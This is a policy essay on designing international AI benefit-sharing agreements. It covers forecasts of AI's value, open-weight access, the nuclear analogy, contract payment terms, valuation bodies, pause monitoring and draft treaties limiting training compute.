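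Recent forecasts of AI's progress have mostly been too low, unlike those for reactors and nodules. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

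Revenue also exceeded the forecasts. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd counted $100 billion by July. Such counts need care, because the companies record sales through partners differently, and a widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI alone later turned out to be about $20 billion too high. Even after that correction, combined revenue exceeded the forecast. OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year in November, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion equals $68 billion a year.

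In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money went on imports. Including the stock-market boom brought the total to about 0.6 percent. Both effects come from spending on AI or from its shareholders' wealth, rather than from people getting more done with it. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

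Todd and Furman can both be right, because models can get much better at mathematics, and companies can pay a lot for them, well before the average firm reorganises its work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If so, AI's civilian value may come late, and later still in countries with few engineers and poor electricity supplies. A treaty's drafters could then make the reverse of the 1957 mistake, predicting the technology correctly but misjudging how soon anyone could use it. No one has yet scored forecasts of AI's value to a developing country, the figure a sharing agreement needs.

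Investors are also unsure how much AI will be worth. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent in a day, to about 12 percent below its October record. According to *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, from Reuters, investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' election gains would slow data centre construction. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

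Stock prices reflect what AI's owners expect to keep, which can move in the opposite direction from AI's value to users. A price war, for example, would hurt shareholders and help almost everyone else. The fall therefore matters more for proposals to share proceeds than for proposals to share access. A fund holding $100 billion of the chip index for poor countries in September would have been worth about $75 billion by the start of December, although the chips were as useful as before.

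### How much of the value would depend on a treaty

Even if AI proves enormously valuable, a promise to share it is worth little to a country that can get most of it anyway. Dennis and colleagues raise the possibility that sharing is redundant for this reason. Their evidence was already strong in early 2025, when ChatGPT and its main competitors were available in most countries and people in more than 150 countries had downloaded free models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times.

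Llama 2 was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. American companies such as Airbnb use them because they are cheap and easy to adapt, which worries some in Congress. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists access for developing regions among the main benefits of releasing weights, but leaves open whether a developer should release any particular model. Releasing weights spreads the benefits without a treaty, so recipients don't commit to any restraint in return. Nuclear suppliers did much the same in 1955, when they declassified their research.

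Prices are falling as well. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Dennis and colleagues had worried about affordability. In early 2025, a month of moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18, or 17 percent of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia and 9 percent in India. At Epoch AI's rate, a month of use at the same capability would cost about 1.3 percent of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia after one year and 0.1 percent after two.

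If a country can already get nine tenths of AI's civilian value on the open market, then a, the share that depends on the treaty, is at most 0.1. If a is 0.1 and the treaty's limits also remove a tenth of the value (r), a and r cancel and b, the forecast value, drops out of the formula. The country will then join if it cares enough about security, however high the forecast.

But the share may not stay so low. Prices fall for capabilities that already exist, while the newest models remain expensive or unavailable. In October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, when only selected users could try it. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A treaty could offer its members a head start on such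 systems, but suppliers would have to renew it with each generation because the open market catches up.

Hardware is scarce too. Brookings's *How to bridge the global AI divide* reports that about 75 percent of the data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States. Demand from data centres has also made memory chips expensive enough to raise the price of phones. Many people in poor countries own no other computer, and someone without a phone would have to buy one to use even a free model. The market researcher IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026).

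A country also doesn't control what it gets on the open market. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), written for the G7 group of rich democracies, warns that a few providers can restrict or withdraw access, and calls for binding access rights. Open-weight models reduce this risk because nobody can take back a downloaded copy, but the developer decides whether to release the next model. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with easier licensing for open-source exports. A later government could tighten those controls.

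In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A treaty that opened the best American systems to these countries would offer them more than it could offer Kenya or Thailand, where ChatGPT was already available. They are also among the states whose restraint other governments would most want, but American officials would be least willing to supply them.

An article in Tech Policy Press calls for fair access to AI that doesn't rely too heavily on American or Chinese control, although those two countries have most of the capability. For now, cheap open models provide some of that access.

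### The argument over the nuclear comparison

Writers on AI policy disagree about whether nuclear history is a useful guide to governing AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons to think it isn't. First, AI is useful across the whole economy, while the most important use of nuclear fission has been the bomb. Second, nuclear technology needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few suppliers can control, and AI has no equivalent input. Chips come closest, but smugglers have brought advanced ones into China despite export controls. Third, the strategic value of AI increases incrementally, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't.

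The article describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. This is a serious problem for Chips for Peace, because good open-weight models and better Chinese chips would both reduce the share of AI's civilian value that depends on the treaty. It is a smaller problem for the nuclear comparison as a whole. Uranium proved plentiful, and the NPT let its members sell reactors to outsiders, yet nearly all members stayed, mostly for security reasons. A bargain that offers access in exchange for restraint needs chips to be scarce. States that fear one another's AI could still agree on limits if chips were plentiful, provided they could check compliance.

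The objection that AI capability is a matter of degree may be the hardest to answer. Under the NPT, states could agree not to build a nuclear explosive device, and everyone understood what that meant. A limit on AI has to set a threshold within a range of capabilities, and training costs fall so fast that a model only a few companies can train this year may be within reach of many next year.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that most of their authors accept such differences. They add that private companies lead in AI whereas governments led in nuclear technology, that software is harder to inspect than uranium, and that no event like Hiroshima has united opinion on AI's risks. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, shows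 that governments once took radical proposals seriously, and provides warnings about what fails.

One such warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States would have handed nuclear technology to an international body. A study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China would have the same objection to any AI agreement that American allies designed around American chips. The failed forecasts for reactors and peaceful nuclear explosions are another warning. They apply to AI whether or not chips resemble uranium, because AI's promised benefits cannot yet be measured either.

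The AI Frontiers article proposes building instead on bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as those for civil aviation and telecommunications. These bodies seldom ask a state to give up anything it badly wants, so they offer little help with restraint, but they can share benefits. The International Telecommunication Union, which the article recommends as a model, reserved a satellite position for every country in the 1980s.

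## Designing an AI benefit-sharing agreement for uncertain value

Economists' estimates of AI's value differ widely, and a treaty that offered a share of that value in return for restraint would have to hold up whichever estimate came true. Its drafters can't improve the forecast much, but they can decide how payments change if it proves wrong and test those terms on paper before anyone signs.

### Three contracts at three values of AI

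Suppose a recipient country would have to give up an AI capability that it values slightly more than the security it gets in return (s − w = −2). The treaty's limits also deprive it of 5 percent of AI's civilian value b. The supplier gains 13 from the recipient's restraint and will pay up to that much for it. These numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. The payment replaces a·b in the condition for staying, so the recipient's net gain is the payment minus 2 minus 5 percent of b, and the supplier's is 13 minus the payment.

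| Net gain (illustrative) | b = 10 | b = 50 | b = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment of 5: recipient | 2.5 | 0.5 | −7 |
| Fixed payment of 5: supplier | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10% share of b: recipient | −1.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 10% share of b: supplier | 12 | 8 | −7 |
| 10% share, at least 3 and at most 12: recipient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10% share, at least 3 and at most 12: supplier | 10 | 8 | 1 |

All three contracts pay 5 if b is 50, so negotiators who trusted that forecast would have no reason to prefer one of them. The fixed payment fails if AI does well, because the limits then cost the country 10 but it still receives only 5. The plain share fails both at b = 10, where the country receives only 1, and at b = 200, where the supplier owes 20 for restraint worth 13 to it. Only the share with a floor and a cap leaves neither side worse off at any of the three values.

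The table omits the values of b at which this bounded share leaves the country slightly worse off, which are those between 20 and 40. At b = 30, for example, the country receives the floor of 3 but needs 3.5 to break even. A floor of 4 would prevent these losses. A fixed payment of 3 plus 5 percent of b would work better, because the 5 percent share rises exactly as fast as the cost of the limits. The country would gain 1 whatever AI was worth, and the supplier would break even at b = 200. However, negotiators would have to know what the limits cost as well as what AI is worth.

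If the limits cost 8 percent of b instead of 5, no contract works at b = 200. The country loses 16 to the limits and needs 18 to stay, but the supplier will pay at most 13. Payments only move value between the two states, which together gain 11 from the bargain before counting the cost of the limits. The limits can therefore cost no more than 11, so the highest workable b is about 137 if they cost 8 percent, 220 if they cost 5 percent and 1,100 if they cost 1 percent. For any higher b, the limits must be narrower.

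The supplier's gain of 13 could change. More valuable AI may also be more dangerous, in which case the supplier would give more in return for restraint, but the country's military option would probably be worth more too.

### Measuring what AI is worth

Tying a payment to b requires measuring b, and there is no settled way to do that. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post on what the United States could offer other countries in return for cooperation on AI, suggests either a fixed sum or a percentage of the profits of an AI index. Profits have the advantage that accountants already audit them, but they can fall while AI's value to users rises. If the price of using a model falls to a tenth of what it was and people use it five times as much, revenue halves. A payment tied to revenue would also halve, even though the country is probably giving up more by accepting the treaty's limits.

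Use is a better guide, and it worked for Intelsat, which based members' shares on their telephone traffic. But AI use is harder to compare over time. A telephone call changed little between 1970 and 1980, while an hour of computing accomplishes far more with a new AI model than with one from three years earlier. Researchers could correct for this by timing a sample of workers with and without AI. That would be slow, and the companies with the best data have a stake in the results because they sell the product.

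National income could in principle be used to measure how much AI adds to a country's economy, but it is too noisy. Suppose a country's growth typically varies by 2 percentage points from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. Average growth over ten years would still vary by about 0.6 points by chance (2 divided by the square root of 10). Nobody could detect an effect as small as Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.07 points a year. An effect of 1.8 points a year, as Anthropic estimates, would be detectable, but only after several years under the treaty.

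If b is really 100, a treaty using the bounded share with a floor of 4 can survive an official estimate that is twice too high, but not one that is half the true value. With an estimate of 200, the supplier pays 12 and still gains 1. With an estimate of 50, the country receives 5 and ends up 2 worse off than it would be outside the treaty, so it has reason to leave. This is a problem because the supplier will argue for the lower figure and will usually have better data.

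### Who revises the figures

The IAEA's 1973 market survey overestimated demand for reactors, with help from the countries selling them. To avoid a similar bias, an AI treaty should leave valuation to a body that doesn't sell AI or depend on money from those who do. Recipients shouldn't control the valuation either, since a value-linked contract would reward them for high forecasts like those some governments gave the IAEA.

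Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sets out a timetable that such a body could use, though it is designed for relaxing limits, not setting payments. The agreement Finke describes caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. It lasts five years, and at the start its members create an organisation to work out the conditions under which more powerful AI would be safe to build. If they can't agree on the organisation's proposals, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke looked at eight earlier treaties and regimes, including START, the ozone agreements and the NPT, and found that none specified conditions that would end it altogether. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

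Payments could follow the same timetable, so that members reconsider limits and payments together. If they relax the limits, the country loses less, and the supplier can fairly pay less.

A known date also invites lobbying. Finke warns that a renewal vote would attract pressure from all sides, and that AI companies confident an agreement would lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand. The members may also fail to agree. NTI's *Risky Business* treats the NPT's three consecutive failed review conferences as a sign of strain in the treaty's central bargain. A deadline alone doesn't help much. The seabed authority, for example, missed its two-year limit for writing mining rules.

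An automatic rule would work better. The valuation body's latest estimate would apply until the members agreed on a new figure, so no member could block it by refusing to vote. Governments dislike letting outsiders decide what they owe, and some would stay out for that reason. The cap makes the rule easier to accept, because each supplier knows at signing the most it could ever owe.

### Chips, access or money

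A supplier can provide chips, access to its models or cash. Of these, chips would most help a country that broke its promise. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival powers, one of them six months behind the other. The follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it from a secret advance then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan chose the model's inputs as a scenario rather than estimating them, but it is hard to dispute that each shipment of chips gives the supplier less time to react to cheating.

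The supplier does keep some leverage, because AI chips wear out or fall behind within a few years and the recipient country needs replacements. Chipmaking equipment lasts much longer. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would therefore normally let members buy chips from one another, but would require a governing council's unanimous approval for sales of chipmaking equipment. The risk is that a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

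Access to a model is easier to control, since the company runs it on its own computers and can cut off a customer. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists further precautions the supplier could take, which are offering narrow models built for medicine or logistics, filtering the answers, limiting the speed, or sharing models one to three generations older than its best. Older models would probably disappoint, because open-weight models trail the best American ones by only months, and a country offered a model three generations old could probably download a better one for free.

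Cash doesn't become redundant in this way, and a country with poor electricity supplies can spend it on power lines. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes both controlled flows of computing power, algorithms and data, and AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Contributions are usually the weak point of such funds, as the IAEA's voluntary fund for technical cooperation shows.

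Because AI may prove valuable in ways nobody expects, the treaty could let each country choose among the three benefits at fixed rates of exchange and switch later. This would have helped under the NPT, where many countries wanted something other than a reactor. But the countries that value the military option most would have the most reason to ask for chips, so chips would tend to go where suppliers least want them. Suppliers could reduce this problem by delivering chips only to inspected data centres and providing money without that condition.

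A supplier can share knowledge about safety with fewer worries than other benefits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that everyone has an incentive to spread solutions to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It compares this to the United States sharing information during the Cold War about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In Gan's model, matched safety research that both countries can verify makes the pause last about a third longer. But a poor country with no frontier AI would get little from this, so safety research suits a bargain between leading powers better than one with recipient countries.

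### Delivery in stages and suppliers that stop paying

Canada couldn't take back the reactor it had supplied to India, but the Soviet Union did take back its customers' used fuel. Similarly, an AI supplier can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back weights it has handed over. A cautious supplier would share dangerous technology only if it could take it back, and would share harmless technology permanently.

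Staging the agreement also protects the recipient. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that both sides begin with small, reversible steps. China, for example, might halt a frontier AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. But halting a programme is a weaker commitment than dismantling it. In Gan's model the commitment also weakens over time, because installed computing power keeps growing during the pause, which makes a restart faster.

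Suppliers have often stopped delivering when circumstances changed. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes how the Trump administration rolled back American work on AI governance and attacked other countries and organisations that tried to coordinate it. A country that had accepted limits in 2024 in return for American help could have faced a government that didn't want the bargain.

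A deposit could help keep the supplier paying. Suppose the supplier in the bounded contract owes 12 and has placed 10 with a third party, which hands the money to the recipient if payments stop. Stopping would then cost the supplier the 10, so it continues paying until its gain from the other country's restraint falls below 2, rather than stopping once that gain falls below 12. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests escrow of this kind, along with sanctions agreed in advance and a record of keeping smaller promises.

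The same post describes a case that none of these tools handles well. A country with a very large lead in AI might become so strong that it could break nearly all its commitments with little harm to itself. Governments that foresaw this might refuse even a deal that would suit both sides. In the supplier's test, a growing lead shrinks g, because the leader needs others' restraint less, while b grows. If g fell to zero, only a deposit as large as the whole payment would keep the supplier to the deal, which amounts to paying in advance.

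Suppliers could pay partly in advance by giving recipients shares in AI companies at the start. The recipients would then own a stake in AI's success, and the supplier couldn't break the agreement simply by not paying. This is probably the best protection available, though a government that no longer cared about its promises could still tax, dilute or seize the shares. The value of the shares would also depend on company profits, which are a flawed measure of AI's value.

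### Benefits as a means of pressure

The ability to withdraw access protects a supplier from misuse, but also lets the supplier threaten a customer for other reasons. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main difficulties of benefit sharing, since a powerful state could use it to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. They add that governments disagree about whether this is a drawback. A state that shares AI to win allies may want that influence.

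Recipients have reason to expect suppliers to use access to AI as leverage. In the 1970s, the United States used reactor finance to stop South Korea's weapons work. That served the NPT's purpose, but a supplier could apply the same pressure in a trade dispute. For a country whose hospitals and tax office ran on a foreign model, suddenly losing access would be worse than never having had it.

A treaty could list the breaches that justify withdrawal and let the independent body decide whether one had occurred. Suppliers would want an exception for emergencies, which might be adapted from a provision in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. That provision lets the head of the treaty's technical body tighten certain limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it. A supplier could similarly suspend access for up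 to thirty days while the independent body examined its reasons.

Slow delivery is harder to police than an open refusal, because export officials can keep asking questions for months without refusing anything. An agreement could require the supplier to pay the cash value of any access it hasn't delivered within, say, sixty days. The recipient would then have to prove only that the supplier had missed the deadline.

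A country can also keep a permanent copy of an older, harmless model from its supplier as a reserve. Being cut off would then set it back some years but wouldn't stop its services, much as a spare load of fuel protects a power company. A second supplier protects it even better. The United States and China both offer AI abroad, and Tech Policy Press notes that their rivalry strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. But a country that can switch suppliers to escape pressure can also switch to escape the limits it agreed to. If one of the two suppliers asks for no restraint, the other can't get much restraint in exchange for access to its AI.

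### Limits that spare ordinary use

The example showed that no payment can make up for limits that cost too much, so keeping the restriction cost r small matters most. Banning only a few dangerous systems would leave nearly all of b intact, but it is hard to decide which systems those are.

Hatz, in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, points out that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade uranium. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check for forbidden research, but deliberately doesn't specify which research to forbid. Most proposals avoid the question by limiting the number of calculations used to train a model, which inspectors can estimate from the chips used and the training time. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed these proposals and found thresholds ranging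 from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

A fixed limit on training computation also weakens every year. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. After four years, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to drop to about 10²² to cap models at the same ability. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in about a week. The lower limit would therefore affect universities and small firms, not just a few large companies. Unless the drafters also restrict research that reduces the computation needed for training, they have to let either the limit weaken or r rise.

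If-then commitments are meant to avoid this choice. A developer promises that if tests show its model has a specified dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, it will stop or add safeguards. Several AI companies have such policies. Hatz describes the arrangement as a bargain in which development continues unless a test sets off an agreed trigger. Until then, r is close to zero, and a country loses nothing if AI turns out to be valuable and safe.

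A country bound by a trigger gives up the benefit all at once, and probably at a bad time, because the most capable models are the most likely to set off a trigger and are also likely to be the most valuable. If stopping means losing 8 percent of b when b is 200, the country is in the same position as in the failed bargain above, except that it signed when it seemed to be giving up nothing. But setting off a trigger is also evidence of danger. A government that has just watched a model design a pathogen may value other countries' restraint far more than it did the year before. Whether the commitment holds depends on which effect is larger, and no country has yet faced this choice with a treaty in force.

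If-then commitments also offer little to most countries. Permission to continue developing frontier AI is worth a great deal to the United States and China but very little to Ethiopia. If-then commitments could serve as the limits in a benefit-sharing agreement, but drafters would have to add the sharing provisions.

Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal is a conditional AI safety treaty, which would turn the same idea into law. AI safety institutes, which some governments have set up to examine advanced models, would test models above a threshold and revise that threshold over time. If an institute judged a model's risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to pause its development. The institutes have the advantage of not selling AI, but those with the most access to frontier models belong to the governments of countries whose companies do.

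Both r and the security the treaty provides depend on how strict the institutes are. The developer must convince them that a model's risk is acceptable, but the British institute has stated that current tests can't certify a system as safe. A model that doesn't show a dangerous skill in testing is probably harmless in that respect, but one that does isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is a long way from making a weapon. Institutes that demanded proof of safety could pause almost any model, which would make r large, while institutes that accepted weak evidence would pause none, and the treaty would give its members little security.

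The review considers several rewards for joining and finds benefit sharing and trade the most promising, but its recommended provisions include neither. The omission matters little for most countries, because they train no models above the threshold and would give up nothing by joining. It would matter for a middle power that hoped to build its own frontier models. One of the reviewed proposals would give such a country a reason to join by having members restrict trade in AI products with countries that don't meet international standards. This would cost the suppliers much less than a payment.

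### Security as the only reason to stay

Payments would matter less if countries wanted the limits for their own sake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), drawn up by scientists from several countries, maintains that no country benefits when AI causes an accident or helps criminals. That is a good reason to share safety research, but it may not be enough to hold a costly treaty together. In the worked example, s is 2 less than w. At b = 200, a country that received no payment would stay only if s exceeded w by at least 10, or by at least 2 if the limits were 1 percent.

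The security reason for an agreement can also weaken over time. In Gan's model, two powers pause without paying each other because each gains from a lower risk of catastrophe. The pause lasts as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains. As computing power grows, the time the follower needs to catch up shrinks from 12 months to less than 6 after two years. A secret advance becomes harder to answer, so monitoring has to become more intensive. In the main example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

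These dates follow from assumed numbers, including a doubling of computing power every six months, and Gan notes that the pause could end earlier if the leader's time to react also shrank. They still cast doubt on the AI Futures Project's plan for a 60-month pause from 2035 to 2040. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project itself puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent. A payment could extend such a pause if one country ran out of reasons to stay before the other did, but not once both had.

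Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute justify their draft agreement almost entirely on security grounds. They believe that superintelligence built with present methods could kill everyone, and that even a 10 percent chance of this would justify a halt lasting decades if necessary. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than some existing models used, and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

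The draft treaty would still allow much ordinary use of AI. People could keep using existing models. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, is "permitted and encouraged", and the technical body could allow larger training runs for self-driving vehicles and medical technology. If most of AI's civilian value comes from such systems, r is small and the treaty gives up little civilian value even if AI does very well. If the value comes mainly from better general-purpose models, the exemptions preserve only a small part of it. Recent progress suggests the second case is more likely, since the models that did so well on FrontierMath were general-purpose. The treaty's drafters concede that it gives up some beneficial capabilities.

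The draft contains no payments, and members get no right to use one another's models. The reward for joining is permission to own more than a small number of AI chips, under supervision. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to outsiders. This makes the treaty-dependent benefit, *a* in the formula, large by taking something away from non-members. The arrangement costs the suppliers little and wouldn't depend on a forecast of what they could afford to pay. But it would look more like a threat than a benefit to a country that can buy chips freely today, and a country too poor to buy them would get nothing.

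The United States and China would control the terms. They would be the first members of the governing council, each could veto decisions by the council's technical body, and together they could amend the treaty for everyone. Other treaty members could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. Every country outside the council would therefore be subject to amendments it hadn't approved, which the United States objected to in the 1982 seabed treaty, and would have no promised share of AI's benefits in return.

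A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large clusters of chips, and accept that other members might still use force if it tried to build superintelligence. Finke's agreement requires only four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have needed to put up a frontier data centre. Finke's shorter period is meant to let members react if an outsider starts to catch up, while the 12-month period is meant to give them time to make sure that a departing member can't race ahead.
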